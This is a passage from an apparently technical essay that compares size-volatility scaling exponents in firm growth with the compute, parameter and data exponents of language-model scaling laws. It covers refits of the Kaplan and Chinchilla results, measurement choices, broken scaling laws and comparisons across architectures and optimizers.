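Only the second term disappears as N grows. With c = 0.1, going from one unit to ten cuts volatility by 56%, and going from ten to a thousand cuts what remains by only 27%. The exponent starts near 1/2 and falls towards zero, much as it does in France. β stays constant only if the correlation weakens as firms grow. Calvino and colleagues calculate that β = 0.18 needs a correlation of about 0.78 in a firm with two units, 0.19 with 100 units and 0.08 with 1,000.

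The physicist Sergey Buldyrev, with Amaral and other colleagues, proposed a reason for such weakening in a companion paper. They modelled a company as a tree in which each manager supervises z others, down to the units at the bottom. The head of the company decides how much every unit should grow. Each manager passes on the policy from above with probability Π, and otherwise sets a new one for everyone below. In a larger tree, more managers stand between two typical units, so the units are less likely to follow the same policy.

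Adding a level to a large tree multiplies the number of units by z and the volatility by Π. The exponent is therefore

β = −ln Π / ln z,

provided that Π is greater than 1/√z. If managers obey less often than that, decisions at the top no longer matter statistically and β is 1/2. With z = 2 and Π = 0.87, β is 0.20: ten extra levels make the firm 1,024 times larger and cut its volatility to about a quarter.

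In the model, carmakers and drug companies might share an exponent because both have layers of managers. But β stays at 0.20 only if Π, the probability that a manager obeys, falls as z, the number of people each manager supervises, rises. Managers who supervise two people must obey 87% of the time, and those who supervise ten must obey 63% of the time. The model includes no mechanism that would push companies towards these combinations.

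### Units of unequal size

Another approach drops the assumption that units are equal in size. A firm with ten products is poorly diversified if one product brings in 70% of its sales. *Compositional Growth Models* (Moran and Riccaboni, 2024) describes this with an effective number of units, 1/Σwᵢ², where wᵢ is unit i's share of sales. If the other nine products split the remaining 30% equally, the firm's effective number of units is two.

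*The Size Variance Relationship of Business Firm Growth Rates* (Riccaboni, Pammolli and colleagues, 2008) models firms as collections of products of unequal size. New products go mostly to firms that already have many, product sizes follow a log-normal distribution, and every product grows independently. The smallest firms have only one product, so their volatility does not depend on size and β is zero. In firms with very many products, no single product matters much and β approaches 1/2. Between these limits, the few largest products dominate, and β changes so slowly with firm size that a plot of the data can look straight.

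Riccaboni and colleagues fitted a formula for this plateau to their simulations:

β ≈ 1/(0.54V + 2.66),

where V is the variance of the logarithm of product size. They regard values of V between 4 and 8 as realistic, meaning that about two thirds of units span two to three orders of magnitude in size. The formula then gives β between roughly 0.14 and 0.2, which would explain why so many studies find values near 0.2. The same model can take a very long time to reach its upper limit. With product sizes taken from the drug industry, Fu, Pammolli and colleagues, in *The Growth of Business Firms*, found an exponent of about 0.20 for firms with up to 1,000 products. Growth rates settled into the bell curve expected of many independent units only above 100,000 products.

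Riccaboni and colleagues tested the model on 7,184 drug companies and their roughly 189,000 products. The companies had a β of 0.188. When the researchers shuffled the products randomly among companies, leaving each product's sales history intact, β rose only to 0.196. This is hard to explain with the hierarchy model, because shuffling destroys any link created by common management. The result does not rule out such links, because products at the same firm were correlated, but larger firms also had larger products, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

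A full simulation, in which products grow independently of one another and their growth does not depend on their size, gave a β of 0.127 for companies. Riccaboni and colleagues call this a close match, but it is a third below the real value. Much of the shortfall probably arises because larger products grow more steadily, with a β of 0.123, while the model assumes a β of zero for products.

### Two curves that bend in opposite directions

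In the drug-industry model, the exponent rises with firm size, from zero towards 1/2, but in the French data it falls from about 1/2 to nearly zero. The model can produce some flattening among giant firms that depend on a few huge products, but it doesn't account for the steep curve among the smallest French firms. Part of the mismatch may come from how a unit is defined. A workshop with one product can still have dozens of customers, and if their orders vary independently, the workshop would behave like a firm with many units.

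Fontanelli and colleagues offer a different model, in which firms compete for business opportunities. Larger firms receive more of them, and more productive firms are more likely to turn them into growth rather than losses. If the largest firms were always the most productive, β would be 1/2 throughout. In practice some large firms are unproductive and tend to shrink while others expand. More opportunities do not average out that difference, so the variance of growth has the form

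σ² = a/S + b,

where a and b are constants. The first term dominates for small firms and the second for large ones.

The data support this explanation only weakly. Volatility falls faster with size in industries where size and productivity are more closely correlated, as the model predicts, but an increase of one standard deviation in that correlation steepens the slope by only about 0.006. The paper also gives two very different averages for the correlation, about 0.17 in its text and 0.70 in a table, without explaining the difference. The formula has the same shape as the one for equal units with a constant correlation, so the bend alone cannot show that productivity is the cause.

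In one of their simulations, they generated firms from the model, whose curve is bent, and fitted straight lines to the results. The lines had average exponents of about 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1, depending on how unequal the firms were in size. Whatever the cause of the bend, a regression can therefore produce the familiar value of 0.2 even when no power law with that exponent exists.

### How a bent curve can give the same slope for decades

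A curve of this kind could also give matching exponents when two eras are compared. Take σ² = 1/S + 0.01, with S in arbitrary units. Between sizes of 1 and 10,000, volatility falls tenfold, which gives an average exponent of 0.25. Firms of the same sizes would give 0.25 again 20 years later. But if every firm had meanwhile become 100 times larger, sizes would run from 100 to 1,000,000 and the average exponent would be only 0.04, even though the law had not changed.

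Firms have stayed closer to the first case, since the distribution of company sizes changed little in the original data. The match that Frey and colleagues found between their two periods is therefore good evidence that the relation between size and volatility was stable over the sizes they observed, but much weaker evidence that the exponent would hold for firms outside that range. AI models keep getting larger, so a similar bend could cause large errors in a forecast of their loss.

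### The case for universality

Some models produce a true power law, which defenders of a universal exponent can cite. In one family, which Moran and colleagues trace to the economist Xavier Gabaix and the physicists Matthieu Wyart and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, unit sizes have a heavier-tailed distribution than the log-normal. The share of units larger than x falls as x^(−μ), with μ between 1 and 2. In a firm with K units, the largest unit's typical size is proportional to K^(1/μ), while the firm's total size is proportional to K. The largest unit's share of the firm therefore falls as K^(1/μ − 1). This share governs the firm's typical volatility, so β = 1 − 1/μ at all large sizes. With μ = 1.25, β is 0.20.

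The economist John Sutton derived a fixed exponent with no adjustable parameters. He assumed that every way of dividing a firm of a given size into units is equally likely, which gives β = 1/4, almost exactly the value Frey and colleagues found for manufacturing. Moran and colleagues consider the assumption hard to justify for firms.

Schwarzkopf, Axtell and Farmer (2010), in *The cause of universality in growth fluctuations*, sought a more general explanation. In their model, every element of a system is replaced at each step by a random number of new ones. Occasional very large draws make volatility decline more slowly with size. The paper reports that the predicted growth distribution fits three very different datasets. But Moran and Riccaboni point out that the model also implies a single firm's size can jump wildly from one period to the next.

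Moran and colleagues tested the Gabaix and Wyart–Bouchaud models on listed US firms and found that both fail in two ways. Extremely volatile firms are rarer than the models predict. Growth rates also keep their fat tails after rescaling by each firm's own volatility, even among large firms, where the models predict something close to a bell curve. But when they divided each firm's volatility by the average for its size, the results had nearly the same distribution at every size, a new regularity that favours universality.

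The physicists who had promoted the universal exponent eventually made a more limited claim. One of them, H. Eugene Stanley, co-wrote the paper with Riccaboni and colleagues, which concludes that the relation is "not a true power law". It proposes that products, firms and markets share a mechanism, and that β depends on how many units they have and how unequal those units are. This explanation fits the scattered estimates better than a fixed exponent does. It also makes β less useful for prediction, because a forecaster can apply an estimate of β to another industry or period only if the firms there have a similar size and internal structure.

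## Refitting published training results

For American manufacturers, the estimate of β rose from 0.20 to 0.25 when researchers changed their method, and hardly changed between eras when the method stayed the same. Estimates of the compute exponent α_C for language models vary much more. The Kaplan law gives 0.050, the Chinchilla law gives about 0.155, and a refit of Chinchilla's own data gives 0.178. Most of this spread comes from how the analysts counted parameters, which equation they fitted and how well their software fitted it, so it is poor evidence that the exponent itself changed.

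### The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They fitted separate power laws for model size N, training tokens D and training compute C:

L = (N_c/N)^0.076, L = (D_c/D)^0.095 and L = (C_c/C)^0.050.

The constants N_c, D_c and C_c depend on how the researchers split the text into tokens. The compute formula assumes that the developer picks the best model size for each budget. None of the formulas includes an irreducible loss, so they all imply that loss could fall to zero. Kaplan and colleagues accepted that the curve must eventually flatten but saw no sign of this in their data.

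Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted one equation to all of them:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^(α_N) + B/D^(α_D).

E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training data. The estimates were E = 1.69, α_N = 0.34 and α_D = 0.28.

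The formula for α_C given earlier follows from this equation. At the best split of a fixed budget C ≈ 6ND, a small shift of compute between model size and training data no longer lowers the loss, which happens when

α_N·A/N^(α_N) = α_D·B/D^(α_D).

The two penalties therefore keep a constant ratio as the budget grows, so they must shrink at the same rate. If the best N grows as C^a, then D grows as C^(1−a), and the rates match when a·α_N = (1 − a)·α_D. This gives a = α_D/(α_N + α_D). Both penalties then fall as C to the power −a·α_N, so

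α_C = α_N·α_D/(α_N + α_D).

The rounded exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, give α_C = 0.0952/0.62 ≈ 0.154, and the unrounded ones, 0.3392 and 0.2849, give 0.155. Under this law, ten times the compute reduces the loss above E by about 30%, whereas under the Kaplan law it reduces the total loss by 11%.

### How fast the best model size grows

The derivation produces two exponents, a and α_C, and the best-known difference between the laws was in a. Kaplan and colleagues put it at 0.73. At that value, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so the same increase in compute should go toward making both the model and the data about three times larger. They tested this advice with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion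 tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used the same compute.

That result is useful for allocating a single compute budget, but we can infer very little about α_C from it, because a depends only on the ratio between α_N and α_D. If both were twice as large, a would stay the same and α_C would double. Two studies can therefore arrive at the same model size and still produce very different forecasts of the loss.

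A poor choice of model size can still change the observed slope. Suppose the Chinchilla equation is true and a developer follows Kaplan's advice. Data then grows only as C^0.27, so the data penalty falls with an exponent of 0.27 × 0.285 ≈ 0.08. At large scale this penalty dominates, and the loss above E falls with about half the exponent it could. Someone comparing models from before and after 2022 might conclude that the scaling exponent had risen, when only how developers chose model size had changed. The effect is small at first. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two policies are about equally efficient in the range Kaplan studied, and that Chinchilla's advantage stays below tenfold across much of the compute range now in use.

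### Embedding parameters and a missing constant

Part of every language model is an embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left these parameters out of N because the results for models of different depths then lined up better. Hoffmann and colleagues counted them. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, worked out how much this choice matters. Across Chinchilla's models, the total number of parameters is close to

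N + 47,491·N^(1/3),

where N excludes embeddings. By this formula, embeddings make up 83% of a model with one million other parameters, about half of one with ten million, and under 5% of one with a billion. Leaving them out therefore understates the size and compute of small models far more than those of large ones, which distorts the slope.

To measure the distortion, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla equation to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, then analysed the curves as Kaplan had. This gave a = 0.74 with Chinchilla's published parameters and 0.78 with a later refit, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five real models with fewer than five million parameters each. Those runs gave a = 0.49 with embedding parameters counted and 0.74 without them.

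When the simulation was repeated for the loss, curves with a true α_C of 0.155 or 0.178 appeared to have exponents of 0.066 or 0.069 if they were fitted without an irreducible loss. Kaplan's direct measurement, with a fixed batch size, was 0.057. The way of measuring therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the gap between Kaplan's exponent and the true values. Somewhat more of the gap remains unexplained if the comparison is with 0.050, Kaplan's estimate for an ideal batch size.

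The missing constant is easy to overlook because omitting it causes little error over a short range. For example, when the loss is 2.7, a curve with E = 1.7 and α_C = 0.155 has a local slope in total loss of 0.155 × 1.0/2.7, or 0.057, which happens to equal Kaplan's measurement. The table compares this curve with a pure power law that has the same starting point and slope.

| Compute (multiple of start) | Loss with E = 1.7 | Loss from a pure power law |
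|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 2.40 | 2.37 |
| 1,000 | 2.04 | 1.82 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.82 | 1.22 |

After a tenfold increase, the two forecasts differ by about 0.03, which an analyst could mistake for noise. The pure power law's forecast for a millionfold increase is well below the lowest loss any model can achieve.

### Training small models badly

Counting is only part of the explanation. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) recreated Kaplan's set-up and corrected it step by step, using more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text and models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table shows how the exponent *a* changed.

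| Set-up | a, OpenWebText2 | a, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Compute of the output layer included | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Settings tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The starting values are above 0.73 because Kaplan's raw estimate was 0.88. The familiar 0.73 already includes a correction for batch size.

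The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model, and warmup is the early phase in which the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan's warmup lasted for about 1.6 billion tokens regardless of model size. At low compute budgets, that was longer than the best training length, so small models needed extra tokens to finish warmup. As a result, the best number of tokens seemed to grow slowly with compute and the best model size quickly.

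Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed a different part of the schedule, the gradual lowering of the learning rate towards the end of a run. Matching this decay to each run changed the exponent a by only about 0.03, and the final set-up reached 0.50 with no decay. Their diagnosis was mostly wrong, although their recommended model sizes were right. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling (2025)* perturbed the analysis further and also concluded that the recommended model sizes are robust.

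The errors affected the slope of the loss curve in opposite directions. Long warmup and poor settings each raised the loss of the smallest runs by up to 0.5 and barely affected the largest, which on its own would make the curve look too steep. Leaving out the output layer understated the compute of small runs, which makes the curve look too flat. In the experiments of Porian and colleagues, these errors nearly cancelled, so the loss curve from Kaplan's set-up lay close to the corrected one.

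They fitted a power law plus a constant for irreducible loss to the corrected runs and found an exponent of about 0.10, twice Kaplan's. The two curves nearly coincide, so most of the doubling probably comes from the added constant rather than from better training. The fit then correctly predicted the loss of a model trained with about three times the compute of the largest earlier runs. That is a short extrapolation, but the fits to the uncorrected set-ups extrapolated poorly.

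The two laws now both give an a of about 0.5, but the compute exponent is still unsettled. An α_C of 0.10 leaves half of the loss above E after a thousandfold increase in compute, while 0.178 leaves 29%. Porian's runs were much smaller than Chinchilla's and used different text and a constant learning rate. The experiments with decay suggest that decaying the learning rate makes the loss fall faster with compute. Any of these differences could have lowered the estimate, and nobody has separated their effects.

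### Refitting Chinchilla's own data

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the Chinchilla paper's equation to results from the same models and obtained different exponents. The original losses were not public, so they used a figure from the paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss, to within about 0.01, from the dot's colour. They recovered 245 runs and excluded five outliers before fitting the equation.

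The refit raised α_D from 0.285 to 0.366 and E from 1.69 to 1.82, while α_N hardly changed. Chinchilla's fitting software had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them, so it stopped before reaching the best fit. One of the paper's lead authors later confirmed this. The same fault explains why the original paper gave a range of only 0.454 to 0.455 for *a*. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs.

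Rounding introduced further error. The published paper rounds α_D from 0.2849 to 0.28. For a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens, that small difference inflates the data penalty by about 13%, because the exponent applies to such a large number.

The refit also removed a contradiction. The original fit implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind had used 20, which is about what the new fit implies.

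| Fit | Irreducible loss in the equation | α_C | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | none | 0.050 | 0.73 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted equation | 1.69 | 0.155 | 0.46 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, same data | 1.82 | 0.178 | 0.51 |
| Pearce and Song, refit analysed Kaplan's way | none | 0.069 | 0.78 |
| Porian and colleagues, tuned runs | fitted | about 0.10 | 0.50 |

A higher α_C sounds like better news for anyone planning a larger model, but here it comes with a higher floor. Putting each set of parameters into the equation, with the best split of compute, gives these losses:

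| Training compute (FLOP) | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| 10^24 | 1.90 | 1.96 |
| 10^27 | 1.76 | 1.86 |

At 10^21 FLOP, which is within the range of the original experiments, the fits predict almost the same loss. At 10^27 FLOP, the fit with the steeper exponent predicts the higher loss. A forecaster testing whether α_C persists therefore needs to check E too, because an error in one can offset an error in the other.

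The printed uncertainties barely reflect such problems. The refit has a standard error of about 0.02 on each of α_N and α_D. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of α_C would be about 0.007, and the move from 0.155 to 0.178 would be more than three times that. A homogeneity test would indicate different exponents, even though both fits describe the same training runs. The change matters less for theory, because Liu and Gore regard both 0.28 and 0.37 as close to their predicted data exponent of one third.

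Even a reliable fitting program cannot recover separate exponents for N and D if every model trains on the same number of tokens per parameter, because N and D then rise together and the data cannot show how much each contributes to the improvement. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation (2026)* fitted scaling laws to runs with a single ratio, then predicted the losses of runs with other ratios. On average, the Kaplan equation accounted for 50% of the variation in those losses and the Chinchilla equation for 78%. In 183 of the 900 Kaplan fits across all the study's designs, the program left both coefficients almost exactly where they started and adjusted only the exponents, so the exponents from those fits partly reflect the program's initial guess.

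### Details that papers leave out

Besiroglu's team could find Chinchilla's error because they could reconstruct enough of the data from the figure. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that most could not be checked so thoroughly. Of the 51, 45 state a quantified law, but only 28 describe how they fitted the curve, 19 provide analysis code and 17 provide the scores or trained models behind the fit. Fifteen do not explain how they counted parameters or compute. In Pearce and Song's small experiment, changing the counting method alone moved the exponent *a* from 0.49 to 0.74.

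Many of the fits also rest on little data. Among papers that report the number of data points, most used fewer than 50 per law, and only 13 of the 51 papers trained any model with more than two billion parameters. Researchers have not agreed on how far beyond its data a law remains accurate. Li and colleagues varied the fitting choices on their own models and found the results fragile. *(Mis)Fitting* concludes that no known procedure guarantees a good fit.

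Frey and colleagues could compare ten sectors because they applied one procedure to all of them. Exponents copied from AI papers don't allow the same comparison, because many lack standard errors and they don't all measure the same thing. A fair comparison has to start from the original losses and fit them all the same way.

### Curves whose slope changes

The fits so far assume that a single exponent exists and that the difficulty lies in measuring it. A broken neural scaling law drops this assumption. With one bend, it has the form

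L = E + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x^(c₁)/d)^(1/|f|))^(−f),

where x is compute, data or model size. Well before the bend, the large bracket is close to 1, and the loss above E falls with exponent c₀. Well after it, the exponent is c₀ + c₁ if f is positive and c₀ − c₁ if f is negative. The constant d determines where the bend occurs, and the size of f determines how gradual it is.

In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) extend this equation to several inputs at once, including model size, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate. The extended equation can also describe losses that fall and then rise again, as happens when a model memorises a small dataset. They fitted it and competing equations to smaller runs, then tested the forecasts on larger runs held out of the fit. Across a varied set of tasks, the unified form was considerably more accurate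 than the Chinchilla form.

The result weakens the case for a single exponent but does not overturn it. Caballero and colleagues show that adding two power laws produces a bend. The Chinchilla equation is such a sum, so if N and D grow in proportion, the slope shifts from the larger of α_N and α_D towards the smaller. The curve for French manufacturers, with variance a/S + b, has the same form. Some of the extra accuracy may therefore come from describing familiar effects more flexibly, or from tasks for which nobody expected a straight line.

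Fitting a flexible equation also requires data on both sides of a bend. Each bend adds three unknowns, c₁, d and f, and a bend far beyond the largest run has almost no effect on the results of smaller runs. One of the paper's examples extrapolates accurately to runs ten times larger in several dimensions at once. This is useful for planning the next model but provides little evidence about a forecast over six orders of magnitude.

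### Letting exponents drift with the calendar

Refits show how uncertain an exponent is at one time. The closest thing to a direct test across eras comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, from early recurrent networks to large transformers, with test results on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. Their main equation is

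L = A·N^(−α_N)·e^(−g_N·t) + B·D^(−α_D)·e^(−g_D·t),

where t is time in years. Better methods lower the coefficients at the rates g_N and g_D, while the exponents stay fixed. From this equation they estimate that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months.

Two alternative versions let the exponents drift over time by making each one a constant plus r·log Y, where Y is the year and r is a drift rate. Drift is the only form of progress in one version, while the other also lets the coefficients improve. To compare the versions, Ho and colleagues left out one model at a time and predicted its loss from the rest.

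| Version | Lowest average squared error |
|---|---|
| No progress over time | 0.063 |
| Only the exponents change | 0.063 |
| Only the coefficients change | 0.049 |
| Both change | 0.049 |

The exponents' drift rates were only about 0.001 to 0.01. Allowing drift did not improve the predictions, whether or not the coefficients could also change, and Ho and colleagues concluded that progress through changing exponents was negligible. At face value, AI shows the same pattern Frey found for manufacturers, with a stable slope and a changing coefficient.

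The meaning of a small drift rate depends on how the analysts measured Y. If Y is the calendar year, log Y rises by only 0.0055 between 2012 and 2023, and a rate of 0.01 changes the exponent by 0.00005. To raise an exponent by 0.01 over the period, r would have to be about 1.8, with a constant near −14 to offset it. Most of the fits penalised large parameters and would have discouraged that solution even if it were true, so the test could barely detect drift. If Y instead counts years from the start of the data, log Y rises by about 2.4 and a rate of 0.01 changes the exponent by 0.024. The upper end of the reported range would then be a substantial change, since 0.024 is a third of the estimated α_N and more than half of the estimated α_D.

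The estimates are also imprecise even without drift. In the main version, α_N is 0.068 with a 95% interval of 0.045 to 0.127, and α_D is 0.040 with an interval of 0.023 to 0.062. The upper end of each interval is nearly three times the lower end, so a true exponent could have risen by half over the decade undetected.

These exponents are far below Chinchilla's, partly because the main equation has no irreducible loss. But when Ho and colleagues added one, its estimated value was near zero and the exponents barely changed. They suspect the range of the data is the cause. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, where the Kaplan and Chinchilla curves have similar slopes. A regression that cannot distinguish those two laws would also have difficulty detecting whether the field had moved from one to the other.

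(Their own comparison mixes two kinds of exponent. They describe their loss as falling roughly as C^(−0.05) and set this beside a value of about 0.3 from Chinchilla, which is a parameter or data exponent. By the formula for α_C, the figures to compare are 0.025 and 0.155.)

Another version of the regression, with separate exponents for transformers, made slightly worse predictions than the main version. Yet in controlled training runs, Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers improve faster with compute than LSTMs do. The regression therefore probably failed to detect at least one real difference between exponents.

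### Which models get published

Published models are not a random sample. Gundlach and colleagues report Whitfill's 2025 objection that a model's training compute is correlated with how efficiently it uses that compute, and that the regression wrongly attributes part of this correlation to progress over time. The original estimate was that better methods between 2014 and 2023 were worth 22,000 times as much compute. Correcting for the correlation might reduce that about tenfold, to roughly 2,000 times.

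Selective publication could cause such a bias. A very large model is newsworthy even if its design is ordinary, but a small model usually needs an unusually good method to be published. The small models in the dataset would then have lower losses than typical small models, and the fitted line would be too flat. The regression would underestimate how much of the improvement came from growing compute and overestimate how much came from the passage of time.

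The same bias affects any test for drifting exponents. If the standard for publishing small models rose during the decade, the fitted line would flatten from year to year even if no method's true slope changed. If transformers steepened the slope over the same years, the two changes could cancel and leave the estimated drift rate near zero. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the related difficulty that better methods and larger budgets tended to arrive together. Adding more models of the same kind would narrow the intervals around the estimates but would not remove either problem.

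## Training experiments across architectures and kinds of data

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of a better method from that of a bigger budget, which records of published models cannot. Researchers train several sizes of each design on the same text, tune every design with similar care and compare the scaling exponents. In such experiments, the compute exponent was nearly the same for a 2017-style transformer and a modern one, but clearly higher for transformers than for the LSTMs they replaced. Exponents differ far more between unrelated kinds of data than between these designs.

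### An LSTM and two transformers on the same text

Gundlach and colleagues compared an LSTM of a type available in 2012, a transformer resembling those of 2017, and a modern transformer. The two transformers differ in activation function, normalisation, learning-rate schedule and how they encode word order. All three designs used the same tokenizer, validation set and training sample from C4, a filtered collection of web text.

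A design that gets less tuning can look worse than it is, so the researchers ran a separate learning-rate search for each design. They tried eight rates at each of 11 widths in short trials and fitted a curve that gives the best rate for any model size. They then trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. Each model saw 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual Chinchilla ratio, so that no run stopped before it reached the compute-optimal frontier. They took the lowest loss each design reached at each level of compute from 10^16 FLOP upwards, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a straight line to the logarithms.

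| Design | Compute exponent α_C | Coefficient | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 | 0.980 |
| 2017-style transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 | 0.998 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 | 0.999 |

The 95% intervals on these exponents are no wider than ±0.001, but they reflect only the scatter of points around each line. Gundlach and colleagues expect larger errors from tuning, the choice of data and the assumed irreducible loss. A homogeneity test based on these intervals alone would omit those errors and reject a common exponent even for the two transformers.

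The last of these, the value of E, seems to matter least. E depends on the text rather than the network, so the three designs should share it, and when the researchers fitted E separately for each design, all three values came out near 1.9. Varying E from 1.6 to 2.2 changed the exponents relatively little, partly because the models were so small that their losses were well above E. At a total loss of 5, an error of 0.1 in E changes the loss above E by about 3%.

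A more serious worry is that the LSTMs may have been tuned less well than the transformers, since engineers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little has been published on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues checked some obvious ways the comparison could be unfair to LSTMs. A two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version at every size and had a lower exponent. Switching off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, improved one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, so they left it off. They concede that better settings might still steepen the LSTM's curve. Two outside results make the exponents more credible. The exponent of 0.093 falls within the range that Porian and colleagues found with the same tokenizer, and Droppo and Elibol reported in 2021 that transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs in models of speech.

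### Compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute

To convert slopes into savings, Gundlach and colleagues treat compute-equivalent gain as a function rather than a single number. If the old method with compute C reaches the same loss as the new method with C/f(C), the gain is f(C). For two power laws with the same E, solving for f gives

f(C) = (A_old/A_new)^(1/α_new) · C^(1 − α_old/α_new),

where A_old and A_new are the coefficients. If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale.

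For the LSTM and the modern transformer, the power is 1 − 0.067/0.093 ≈ 0.28, so the gain nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. For the two transformers, the power is about 0.04, so the modern version's advantage grows by only 10% with each tenfold increase, or by a factor of about 1.8 over a millionfold increase. This slow growth is the basis for calling the changes since 2017 scale-invariant. Within the transformer family, the exponent persisted closely enough for most planning, but not to the precision of the printed intervals.

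When a gain grows with compute, its size also depends on which method's compute one holds fixed. Gundlach and colleagues use 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the level for 2023. According to the rounded fits, a modern transformer would need about 1/370 of that compute to match an LSTM trained at that level. The same fits imply that an LSTM would need about 3,600 times that compute to match a modern transformer trained at that level.

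The paper's historical estimate holds the newer model's compute fixed. It multiplies 352 for the change from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7 for the change from Kaplan's model sizes to Chinchilla's, and 2.6 for everything else, which gives a gain of about 3,360 times by 2023. The regression by Ho and colleagues gave 22,000 times. On a log scale, the first two changes, whose value grows with compute, account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain.

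Such a total depends heavily on the 0.026 gap between the LSTM's and transformer's exponents. Gundlach and colleagues widened and narrowed this gap by 25%, equivalent to moving the LSTM's exponent by 0.0065.

| What stays fixed when the exponent changes | Lowest total gain | Highest total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at 10^16 FLOP | 485 | 35,860 |
| Coefficient | 17 | 2.16 million |

The wider range exaggerates the uncertainty. A coefficient is the height of the line at 1 FLOP, and tilting the line around that point changes the predicted loss above E at 10^16 FLOP by more than 20%. The experiment measured the loss at 10^16 FLOP, so the data rule out such curves. Tilting the line around its height at 10^16 FLOP instead keeps it consistent with the measurement, and the highest estimate is still 74 times the lowest. The largest transformer in the scaling runs used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, almost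 five orders of magnitude below the 2023 level.

### Changes to single components

Gundlach and colleagues also swapped components of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer one at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Normalising signals after each block of the network took 1.87 times as much compute as normalising them before it. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) took 1.67 times as much as the AdamW optimizer. An older encoding of word order took 1.44 times as much as a newer one, and an older activation function took 1.17 times as much as its newer replacement. Learning rate schedules differed by less than 5%.

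These gains do not multiply. If they did, the four changes that separate the two transformers would have produced a 3.55-fold gain, but the fitted curves showed a 1.33-fold gain. Between the LSTM and the modern transformer, the product of the separate gains was 21.7, while the measured gain was 7.9. An older component may work badly in a network designed around its replacement, so an experiment that reverses only that one change can overstate the replacement's value.

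The researchers did not measure the slope for each of the four components separately. Since all four together moved the exponent by only 0.004, one could have had a large effect only if another offset it. Chen and colleagues trained a transformer that gains layers partway through a run, and its advantage grew with compute, so this result does not extend to every change to a transformer.

### Optimizers

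An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. SGD changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how the loss responds to that weight. Adam and its variant AdamW rescale each step by the size of recent gradients. Muon, a newer method, updates each matrix of weights as a whole and makes the update roughly the same size in all of the matrix's directions.

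Gundlach and colleagues found almost the same slope for SGD and AdamW, although training with SGD was less stable and its curve bent slightly at the start. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026), by contrast, reports a compute exponent of 0.021 with AdamW and 0.005 with SGD across five small transformers. Both values are surprisingly low, since the modern transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' study would have a slope of nearly 0.06 at a loss of 5 even without subtracting E. The SignSGD paper's experiment used a constant learning rate, and probably neither optimizer was close to its best performance.

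A toy model shows how tuning can produce such a disagreement. In *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer network to match another network's choices among 128 classes. During a single run with SGD, the loss fell with an exponent of about one third. With Adam, the loss curves bent, so no single exponent described them. When they used the best learning rate and batch size for each amount of data, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.341 under either optimizer. Five other optimizers, including Muon, also gave results consistent with one third.

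The two comparisons differ because Adam's best learning rate falls roughly as D^(−0.25), where D is the amount of data, while SGD's best rate hardly depends on D. Using one rate throughout would worsen Adam's results in part of the range and change the slope of its fitted line. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports a similar pattern as language models grow, with the best learning rate falling as N^(−0.52) for AdamW and about N^(−0.42) for Muon, where N is model size.

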